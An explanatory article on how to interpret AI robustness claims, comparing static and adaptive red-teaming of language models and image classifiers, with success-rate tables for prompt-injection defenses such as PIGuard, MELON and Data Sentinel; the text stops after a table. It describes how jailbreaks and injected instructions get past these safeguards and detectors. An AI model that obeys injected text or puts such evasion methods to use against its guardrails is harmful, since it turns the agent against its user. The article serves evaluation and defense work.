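# Adjusting Robustness Claims for the Strength of the Red Team That Tested Them

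## What a robustness result says, and about which attackers

An AI system's robustness is how well it keeps to its safety rules when someone is trying to make it break them. Developers and outside evaluators measure it by attacking the system and counting how many attacks succeed. Most of this work concerns large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents built on them to read email, browse the web or run programs for a user. The result is often a single percentage, such as 97% of attacks resisted. The same system could have had a very different result against other attackers.

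### Red teams, judges and the attack success rate

A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's collaboration, but adds that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or criteria. So "we red-teamed the model" could describe an afternoon with volunteers or months of specialist work.

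Much of the testing concerns two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that a user employs to get a model to give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in material the model reads, to turn it against its user. For example, an email assistant might open a stranger's message that contains a hidden instruction to forward private files. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, treats direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists defenses against prompt injection among the priorities for AI agents.

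A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. For example, the attacker might be a member of the public who wants usable instructions for a banned weapon and has an ordinary paid account, a free week and no inside knowledge of the filters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide written mainly with image classifiers in mind, argues that a defense without a threat model is often either impossible to refute, or trivial to refute because an attacker with no limits could simply rewrite the model. Someone who beats the system under conditions that the threat model excludes may have learned something useful, but has not refuted the claim.

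A judge also has to decide whether each attack worked. The judge may be a person, a program that searches the reply for certain phrases, or another language model that reads the request and the reply and returns yes or no. The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that the judge marks as successful under stated rules. Suppose a red team picks 50 forbidden requests and tries each of them 4 times, which makes 200 attacks, and the judge marks 30 as successes. The rate per attack is 30/200, or 15%. If the 30 successes fall on 20 of the 50 requests, the rate per goal is 20/50, or 40%. Robustness is one minus the success rate, so the same results give a robustness of 85% per attack or 60% per goal.

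The judge's mistakes directly affect the measured success rate. If an expert rereads all 200 replies and finds that 6 of the 30 successes were harmless and that the judge missed 10 real ones, the count becomes 34 and the rate per attack 17%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore distinguish the judge from the success criteria, which can be pictured as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks the stated policy. The evaluator wants to know which replies meet those criteria, and the judge is often a highly imperfect substitute for them.

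*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) shows how many testing choices go into one robustness figure. The security team started with 808 prompts and used a testing program to turn them into about 15,000 attacks, using eight strategies graded from basic to advanced. For the advanced strategy, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the attacker's messages in conversations of up to 20 turns, and GPT-OSS 120B served as judge. The team reports robustness, which is one minus the attack success rate, so higher is better. They warn that lower is better in another table in the same paper.

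### Worst-case robustness, and why a test gives only an upper limit

An ordinary accuracy test averages results over sampled cases. This suits mistakes that occur at random, but an attacker searches for cases that fail. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure. An attacker might do far better and, once they find the failure, can use it again.

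Worst-case robustness is performance against the strongest attacker the threat model allows. Call the set of all permitted attacks *T*, and let *s*(*a*, *g*) equal 1 if attack *a* achieves goal *g*, and 0 if it does not. The worst-case success rate is then

*W* = the average over goals *g* of the maximum of *s*(*a*, *g*) over all attacks *a* in *T*

and worst-case robustness is 1 − *W*, the share of goals that no permitted attack achieves. Nobody can compute this directly for a large language model, because *T* includes every text that a permitted attacker could send. A real red team tries only some of *T*. Call its measured success rate *M*, worked out in the same way over the attacks it did try. The maximum over part of a set cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set, so *M* ≤ *W*, and the measured robustness 1 − *M* is at least as high as the true worst case. It is an upper limit.

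Suppose a system is tested on ten attack goals. A first attacker has one method, which achieves goals 1 to 4, so measured robustness is 60%. A stronger attacker has that method and another, which achieves goals 3 to 7. The two methods together achieve seven goals, so measured robustness drops to 30%. If the new method had failed on every goal, the figure would have stayed at 60%, because the first method would still achieve goals 1 to 4. The example counts a goal as lost if any method achieves it, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. It also assumes that the system and the goals stay fixed and that the judge identifies successes correctly. A judge who counts harmless replies as successes can make measured robustness lower than true robustness.

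The result of a later, better attack therefore replaces the earlier one. If the inventors of a defense reported 99% and someone else's attack cut that to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want everyone to quote 80% from then on, because the original result is wrong. Such corrections have been common, and some figures have fallen very far once attackers adapted their methods to the defense.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) also studied image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They call the gap between a model's true risk and the risk measured against a particular attacker the model's *obscurity* to that attacker. If permitted attacks could achieve 60 of 100 goals and the red team's attacks achieve 5, the obscurity is 55 percentage points. In ordinary testing, the error on a held-out sample is an unbiased estimate, and a larger sample brings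 it closer to the truth. Risk measured against one attacker always errs on the low side, and repeating the same attack on more examples does not correct this. A developer can improve the measured figure by removing weaknesses or by making them harder for the usual attacks to find, and the percentage alone does not show which happened.

Measured robustness can be well above the true figure. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested defenses that randomly alter a prompt before a safety filter reads it. Measured robustness was above 60% even when the attack could add 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a request. They expected the true figure to be quite low, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request appears to mean. They concluded that the randomness had made working attacks harder to find but had not removed them.

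They then looked for a lower limit on the filter's robustness. A mathematical proof called a certificate can provide one by guaranteeing that no change up to a certain size flips the filter's verdict. For a randomized filter built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the guarantee on one standard set of harmful requests covered changes to about two tokens on average, far fewer than in a 20-token attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that such guarantees also cover only the examples for which someone has worked them out.

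A test by a strong attacker gives some assurance about weaker ones. An attacker who knows everything about the system should do at least as well as one who sees only its replies, so Chen and colleagues treat robustness against the fully informed attacker as a cautious estimate of robustness against the less informed one. They add that a defense that fails against a fully informed attacker may still be useful in practice, because most attackers have less information. The failure sets an upper limit on worst-case robustness, but the defense may still protect well against the attackers it actually faces. To judge whether it does, the evaluator needs some idea of who they are.

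### Why 99% and 80% do not rank two systems

Suppose system A stops 99 of 100 attacks that its red team copied from published collections and ran unchanged. System B stops 80 of 100 attacks made by experts who studied B beforehand. A buyer who sees only "99%" and "80%" will probably choose A.

Nobody has tried the experts on A or the copied attacks on B. The table fills in those missing results in two invented ways.

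| Attacks stopped, out of 100 | Copied attacks | Attacks by experts who studied the system |
|---|---|---|
| If B is stronger: system A | 99 (measured) | 35 |
| If B is stronger: system B | 100 | 80 (measured) |
| If A is stronger: system A | 99 (measured) | 95 |
| If A is stronger: system B | 90 | 80 (measured) |

Every measurement made so far is consistent with two possibilities: A fails as soon as a competent attacker tries to break it, or A is more robust than B against every attacker. Knowing that A's worst-case robustness on its test goals is at most 99% and that B's is at most 80% does not show which is larger.

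More attacks of the same kinds would not settle the comparison, because A and B were tested under different conditions. With a sample of 100, the usual 95% confidence intervals run from about 95% to almost 100% for A and from about 71% to 87% for B. They do not overlap, so the difference is statistically significant, but the intervals account only for chance, not for the different conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such results to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Both numbers may be accurate, but the comparison is worthless because they estimate different things. In the researchers' account, an attack success rate estimates a probability that is meaningful only once someone has fixed the criteria for success, the range of goals and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's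 resources and information.

Carlini and colleagues warned against comparing two defenses tested with different attacks, especially when one attack is strong and the other weak. If anything, B's lower figure is more informative, because people who knew the system and were trying to beat it failed 80 times. A's figure mainly shows that old attacks do not work on A without modification, which is a useful but modest result. This does not show that B is safer. To rank the two, evaluators would have to test both against comparable attackers, or collect enough overlapping results to use item response theory, a statistical method that can place attacks and models on one scale.

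### Three questions behind one percentage

Even when the same red team attacks both systems with the same effort, a single percentage does not distinguish between how often attacks succeed, what resources an attacker needs to succeed, and how likely it is that an undiscovered attack exists.

The attack success rate most directly measures how often attacks succeed, but only for attackers like those in the test, with the same number of tries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) plots the prompt-injection results that developers reported for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, counting the attacks that succeeded within 10 attempts. The rate fell over the period but remained relatively high. This kind of rate is useful to a company that expects a steady stream of similar attacks. If 10,000 arrive in a month and 1% succeed, the company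 should plan for about 100 incidents.

The cost of a successful attack can differ enormously between systems with the same attack success rate. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed against each of two systems, and attempts are independent, so a success takes 50 tries on average. Against one system, a script makes each try for 50 cents, so a success costs about $25. Against the other, each try takes a specialist a day at $800, so a success costs about $40,000. Almost anyone could mount the first attack, but far fewer people could mount the second. Work on image classifiers offers a precedent for reporting what a success requires. An attacker who may alter a picture without limit should always succeed eventually, so Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators in that situation to report how much alteration success required instead of the success rate.

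Whether an undiscovered attack exists is the hardest of the three questions to answer, and it may matter most for rare, severe harms. A red team can make 10,000 attempts without a success, and a week later someone else can publish a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The success rate would then jump, and anyone who can copy the method would need almost no effort, even though the system had the same weakness during the test.

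Bengio and colleagues note that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, because flaws frequently escape red teams, particularly those with limited access or resources. They add that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly change what a test finds. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation would have detected a weakness if the model had one, which is easier to reason about than whether the model has any weakness at all. Suppose ten systems each have one serious weakness, and a red team finds such a weakness 3 times in 10. On average, the team will find nothing in seven of the systems and report an attack success rate of 0% for each.

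## How results change when attackers adapt to the defense

A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defense being tested, while an adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat that defense. Developers of defenses have often tested them with static attacks, or with weak adaptive ones, and reported that very few attacks succeeded. Other researchers then attacked the same defenses more carefully, and most of the reported robustness disappeared. This happened first with image classifiers, from 2017 on, and again with language models in 2025.

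### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label these inputs correctly had had little success, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know that a detector existed, the second knew its type and how its developers had trained it, and the third also knew its internal parameters.

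All ten defenses failed against the fully informed attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against the attacker who knew nothing about them. Many of the original tests had used quick, weak attacks, and some had used only MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Defenses tend to look better on MNIST than on color photographs.

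One detector caught 98.5% of the altered digits when the attack was not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner used the same attack method against the classifier and detector together, the attack succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger.

Another detector ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers disagreed. It still caught 60% of the altered images from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. The attack was maximizing a quantity that guided its search poorly, and after they replaced that quantity, it succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt could have truthfully reported that the detector caught most attacks in an adaptive test.

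A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of robustness against attackers who knew the whole system. Such attackers normally find a mistake by repeatedly following the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Seven of the nine defenses relied on making the gradient useless, sometimes by accident. Altered images that fooled the classifier still existed, but attackers could no longer find them by following the gradient. With methods that restored a usable gradient, the researchers broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly.

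One of the broken defenses randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers' strongest attack left the classifier's accuracy at 32.8%. They had dismissed an attack covering more of the random choices as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues carried one out and brought accuracy to zero. Another defense combined a special encoding of pixel colors with adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, well below what adversarial training had achieved without the encoding.

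The two defenses that held up against later attacks both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy on a standard set of color images, which was a real gain. The other's developers had attacked their own model properly and claimed only about 16% accuracy, so there was little to correct. A claim can therefore survive later attacks because the original test was strong, even if the defense is not.

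In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist. They included each item because it would have exposed the flaw in several evaluations that later proved wrong. They ask evaluators to attack the complete defense and to rework existing attacks for it, since researchers had tuned the default settings against older defenses. They also warn that a useless defense could satisfy every item and that some of the strongest known defenses did not.

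By 2020 nearly all new defense papers included adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether this had made robustness claims reliable. They chose thirteen defenses from major conferences to represent different ideas, and circumvented all thirteen. Most of the defenses made a baseline model no more robust.

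Tramèr and colleagues' attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Developers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke another defense without considering what breaking their own would require. In other cases, the developers' attack maximized a score that did not track success, so it could have failed even if it had found the highest possible score. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own analysis.

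Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to automate the testing of defenses as far as possible. They noted that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guide could evaluate their defenses badly. Their AutoAttack combines four different attacks, one of which does not use gradients, and requires no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and the reduction was more than 10% for 13 models.

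Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models, treats it similarly. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the leaderboard as listing each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, so the second figure can reflect a tailored attack that does better than AutoAttack.

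### Twelve defenses for language models

Image researchers had automated attacks that needed little compute and worked better than anything a person could do by hand. Automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of compute, and skilled people regularly outperform them. Developers of language model defenses therefore tested them on fixed collections of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran generic attack programs with small compute budgets. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) considered this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier, and attacked twelve published defenses to show what these tests had missed.

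All four kinds of attacker repeat the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring it, keeping the best attempts and revising them.

- The gradient attacker estimates which changes of wording would help. The team found this method unreliable for text and used it on only one defense.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that improves through training on the scores of its own attempts.
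- The search attacker keeps a pool of attempts and has a language model write variations on the promising ones, with up to 800 queries to the target.
- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defense, the team picked the attackers they expected to do best and checked every attack by hand to make sure it had not merely fooled the scoring program.

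Three of the defenses consist of instructions to the model. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the search attacker succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, is an automatically optimized instruction meant to stop jailbreaks. It failed against 98% of reinforcement-learning attacks and 96% of gradient attacks.

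Training the model on examples of attacks did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The reinforcement-learning attacker had a 100% success rate against both Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense, and StruQ, which trains the model to separate instructions from data.

Four of the defenses were detectors, separate classifiers that screen what the model reads or writes. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

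The remaining two defenses depend on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden phrase while ignoring the suspicious text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of tampering. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past it in every case and made the target perform the attacker's chosen task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as on an undefended model. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same actions. The search attacker succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time when it knew the design details.

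Much of this testing used AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that do office tasks. The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo for its own static attack and for the search attacker, with each defense tested on two models.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
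| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. A developer who used that attack to test a new defense on that model would have measured a 0% success rate and could easily have credited the defense. Against the search attacker, PromptGuard left the success rate at 75%, the same as with no defense, while Spotlighting lowered it to 47%.

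Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted, each pairing a defense with a particular model. The search succeeded in 69% of them. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, although the contest organizers had not told participants that defenses might be in place.

This comparison somewhat favors the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario independently, while the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% of them and the other two did worse than the search. A company that hires one good red-teamer is therefore unlikely to see the 100% success rate that the contest's participants reached together.

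Nasr and colleagues did not test designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted material, so injected text cannot change which actions it takes. They left these designs out because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. Even so, because the study excluded them, its result does not prove that every defense against prompt injection fails.

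### The size of the gap, defense by defense

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, repeated the comparison on two smaller open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested seven existing defenses that Nasr and colleagues had also attacked, plus their own new defense, RETA. They ran five static and six adaptive attacks against each defense on AgentDojo. The table shows the success rate of the most successful attack of each type.

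| Defense | Qwen3-4B, static | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 35.0% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
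| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 6.4% | 32.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 20.0% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

Averaged over the seven existing defenses, the worst-case rate rises by 20.1 percentage points on Qwen3-4B, from 21.7% to 41.8%, and by 11.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B.

Adding such an average, 20 points, to a static result does not reliably estimate the adaptive one. In the table, this rule predicts about 26% for PIGuard on Qwen3-4B, where the measured rate was 50%, and about 46% for Prompt Sandwiching, where it was 27.5%. A multiplier does no better, since PIGuard's rate rose almost ninefold while Spotlighting's rose by about 15%. The ranking of the defenses also changes, with PIGuard looking far better than Prompt Sandwiching against static attacks and far worse against adaptive ones.

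The gap also depends on the attacker. Prompt Sandwiching held adaptive attacks to a 27.5% success rate in the study by He and colleagues, while the search attack of Nasr and colleagues beat it more than 95% of the time on most of the models they tried. The study by He and colleagues used a version of the same search, but with 200 runs against the target instead of 800, and with different target models and test cases. Nasr and colleagues also warn that their results may not be comparable across defenses, because they tested each one largely by the procedure in its original paper. A discount based on either study would depend on all of these choices.

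Part of the measured gap may have causes other than adaptation. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, and they picked cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. That choice probably raises the adaptive rates above what they would be on the full set, while the small attack budgets lower them. With 40 cases, each success moves the rate by 2.5 percentage points, so the smallest gaps in the table amount to one or two cases.

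RETA did well in these tests. It trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request, rather than judge whether text looks like an attack. A second model generates the training attacks and is rewarded both for succeeding and for finding new strategies. None of the six adaptive attacks had a success rate above 7.5% on Qwen3-4B or 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, and the averages were 2.9% and 3.8%. The agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 61.9% to 60.8% on Qwen3-4B and from 48.5% to 45.4% on Llama-3.1-8B.

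This result is promising, but it comes from RETA's own developers, who used limited attack budgets and no human attackers. All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also done well in their developers' tests, most of which included adaptive attacks. MetaSecAlign, the best of the older defenses in these tests, let through at most 25% of attacks here but 96% when Nasr and colleagues attacked it, though they used a different model. RETA's 7.5% could rise in the same way when outsiders attack it with larger budgets.

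### Why the gap arises

The title *The Attacker Moves Second* describes the main reason results change when attackers adapt. The success rate of a set of attacks *A* against a defense *d* can be written *M*(*d*, *A*). In a static test, the attacks are chosen first. The developer knows them, or others much like them, and keeps adjusting *d* until *M*(*d*, *A*) is small. In an adaptive test, the defense is fixed first, and the attacker looks for an *A* that makes *M*(*d*, *A*) large. The gap between the two results depends on how much of the developer's success was specific to the original attacks.

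A detector trained on known injections learns what those look like, so an attacker can keep the same goal and reword the text until it no longer resembles anything in the training set. He and colleagues argue that all four types of defense they tested share this weakness, because each one reacts to features of the untrusted text, which the attacker controls. None of them uses the user's request, which the attacker cannot change, in its decision. This could explain why PIGuard had both an excellent static result and the largest gap.

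Adding adaptive attacks to the training set does not always make a model more robust. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues used an automated attacker to generate new training examples for Qwen3-4B. The attacker found two patterns that worked and mostly repeated them. After training, the model resisted attacks like those it had seen, but the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about image classifiers, which adversarial training made meaningfully robust only when the developer generated fresh attacks against the model throughout training.

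The broken image defenses of 2018 left the model's mistakes in place but blocked the usual method of searching for them, which increased what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity.

Feedback widens the gap further because an adaptive attacker can use each failure to improve its next attempt, which a static attack cannot do. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker of Nasr and colleagues began with simple attempts that all failed, so a test that ended early would have recorded only failures. Midway through training, the attacker found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defense.

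### Whether such attackers are realistic

A developer might object that these studies assume unrealistically strong attackers. Nasr and colleagues allow large amounts of computing power and sometimes full knowledge of the defense, and they say they were not studying how hard each defense is to break. Most real attackers have less time, less money and no access to the design. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) noted that research on breaking image classifier defenses had mainly considered fully informed attackers, which left open whether the same defenses would hold against attackers who adapt but cannot see inside the system.

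In security practice, Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Attackers can learn a design from leaks, former employees, or their own experiments. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep some information secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The general design of a filter does not meet that standard.

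Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues make the same argument about a defense that takes a day to break on a cluster of graphics processors. Security can depend on the amount of computation an attack requires, as it does in cryptography, but breaking cryptography would require more computation than any existing technology could deliver.

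The measurements also weaken the objection. The contest participants beat the defenses without knowing about them, and the search attacker had a 76% success rate against MELON before it learned anything about the design. The search also did not need unlimited resources. When it succeeded on AgentDojo, the first success took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defense.

The objection is stronger when estimating how many incidents to expect, because that number depends on which attackers turn up and the resources an attack requires. Knowing the defense raised attackers' success rate against MELON by 19 percentage points. Athalye and colleagues broke an image defense that rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images, and its developers told them it may be stronger against an attacker who does not know the exact process. A developer can reasonably claim robustness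 against such a limited attacker, but then has to name the limits and test with an attacker who adapts within them, since running old attacks unchanged does not test even this narrower claim.

For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some detectors failed even against it. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues write that the pair regretted not making this explicit, and ask researchers to stop citing the 2017 paper in support of that threat model.

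### What a weak defense is still worth

Many real attackers copy what they find online, and even a weak defense may stop most of them. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, static attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time on average with no defense and 3.3% of the time with the PIGuard detector. PIGuard did not help on average against the six adaptive attacks, which succeeded 33.8% of the time with it and 32.1% without it. Nasr and colleagues likewise describe detectors as limited but useful, since they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

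Some weak defenses do little even against static attacks. Spotlighting reduced the average success of static attacks on Qwen3-4B only from 33.3% to 29.1%. The contest results were also mixed. In one task on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%. In another, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. These contest rates are rough, because participants ranged from beginners to experts and the scoring encouraged them to keep submitting shorter versions of attacks that already worked.

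A defense can also reduce how much legitimate work an agent completes. Nasr et al. found that PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed by an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro from about 74% to 39%. He et al. saw no such loss on Qwen3-4B when there was no attack, but under static attack the agent completed the user's task 33.8% of the time with PIGuard and 44.5% without it. Whether the protection is worth the loss depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm each one does.

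Combining several weak defenses does not reliably produce a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of image defenses against adaptive attacks and found that they were not significantly more resilient than the individual defenses. Nasr and colleagues also got past several language-model guardrails at once.

The protection against casual attackers can also weaken over time. Once somebody publishes an adaptive attack that works, others can copy it without understanding the defense. PIGuard's tenfold reduction applies to the attacks in circulation when He and colleagues tested it, and a developer who relies on that figure would need to repeat the measurement as new attacks appear.

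## Making success rates comparable: attempts, goals and judges

Besides using different methods, the adaptive attackers described above could make many more tries at each goal than the static ones, and in the tests of RETA they faced a smaller, selected set of cases. Such differences can change an attack success rate by tens of percentage points even when the attacker and the target stay the same. An evaluator can treat a gap between two rates as evidence about the attackers only if both rates rest on the same definition of success, goals, number of tries, attack and target configuration, and judge.

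### Two conditions for a valid comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that are worth comparing. Two tests fail this condition if one allows 50 tries at a goal and the other allows one, even if their judges are flawless. The second, *measurement validity*, requires each rate to be an accurate estimate of its own quantity. Tests with identical rules still fail this condition if the judge makes more mistakes on one system's replies than on the other's.

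Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues compared their own method, Generation Exploitation, with GCG, an automated search for text to append to a request. On a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. GCG revised its text over 500 steps, but they scored only one reply, to the final version. For Generation Exploitation, they collected 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 text-generation settings, and counted the goal as achieved if the most promising reply passed the judge. Even if each reply has only a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 392 succeeds. The two rates therefore do not show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that scoring 392 of GCG's 500 intermediate versions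 would have been fairer.

They then repeated part of the experiment to isolate the effect of the settings. With one reply per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under most settings. With 49 replies, it rose with temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and 49 tries were enough for those small chances to produce successes.

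The baseline needs the same number of tries as the attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries per goal, against sending the plain request once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had a reported success rate of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from asking 50 times.

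*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with another set of 50 requests. The same Llama 2 model complied with none of them when each was tried once. When each was tried 100 times, a language-model judge counted at least one success on 50% of the requests, and an author's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. An evaluator who tried a jailbreak 100 times and the plain request only once would have credited the jailbreak with successes that required no jailbreak.

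### Which goals, and how many

A success rate is also meaningful only if models should refuse the requests it is based on. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, each meant to violate a major provider's usage policy, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that some were for ordinary information, such as tips for using adult dating apps. They judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would violate nothing. Chu and colleagues had counted models as failing on between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak, and on 80% or more in some categories. A model that explains how adult websites charge their subscribers has not broken a safety rule, so these rates overstate how unsafe the models were.

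Comparisons between categories of harm have a related problem, because nobody has calibrated how hard the requests in each category are. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. A higher success rate for political requests than for violent ones may mean that the model is weaker on politics, or only that the political requests in the test were milder. The comparison makes sense if both sets are sampled from real users' requests, but then it measures how often each kind of failure occurs in use, not how well the model resists a determined attacker.

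The number of goals limits how precisely a success rate can be measured. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used collections contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that researchers often test on a subset, sometimes as few as 40, without fully explaining how they chose it. If attacks achieve 75 of 150 goals, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two systems tested on separate samples of that size would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing both systems goal by goal on the same list can reveal smaller differences, but only if the team that tested first published its list.

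### Attack settings and the target's context

Many attack methods have adjustable settings, and published comparisons often report results for only one combination. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) ran one attack with 36 combinations of settings on 100 harmful requests. The table gives the success rate of the best combination, the average over all 36, and the share of requests on which at least one combination succeeded.

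| Target model | Best combination | Average | At least one combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

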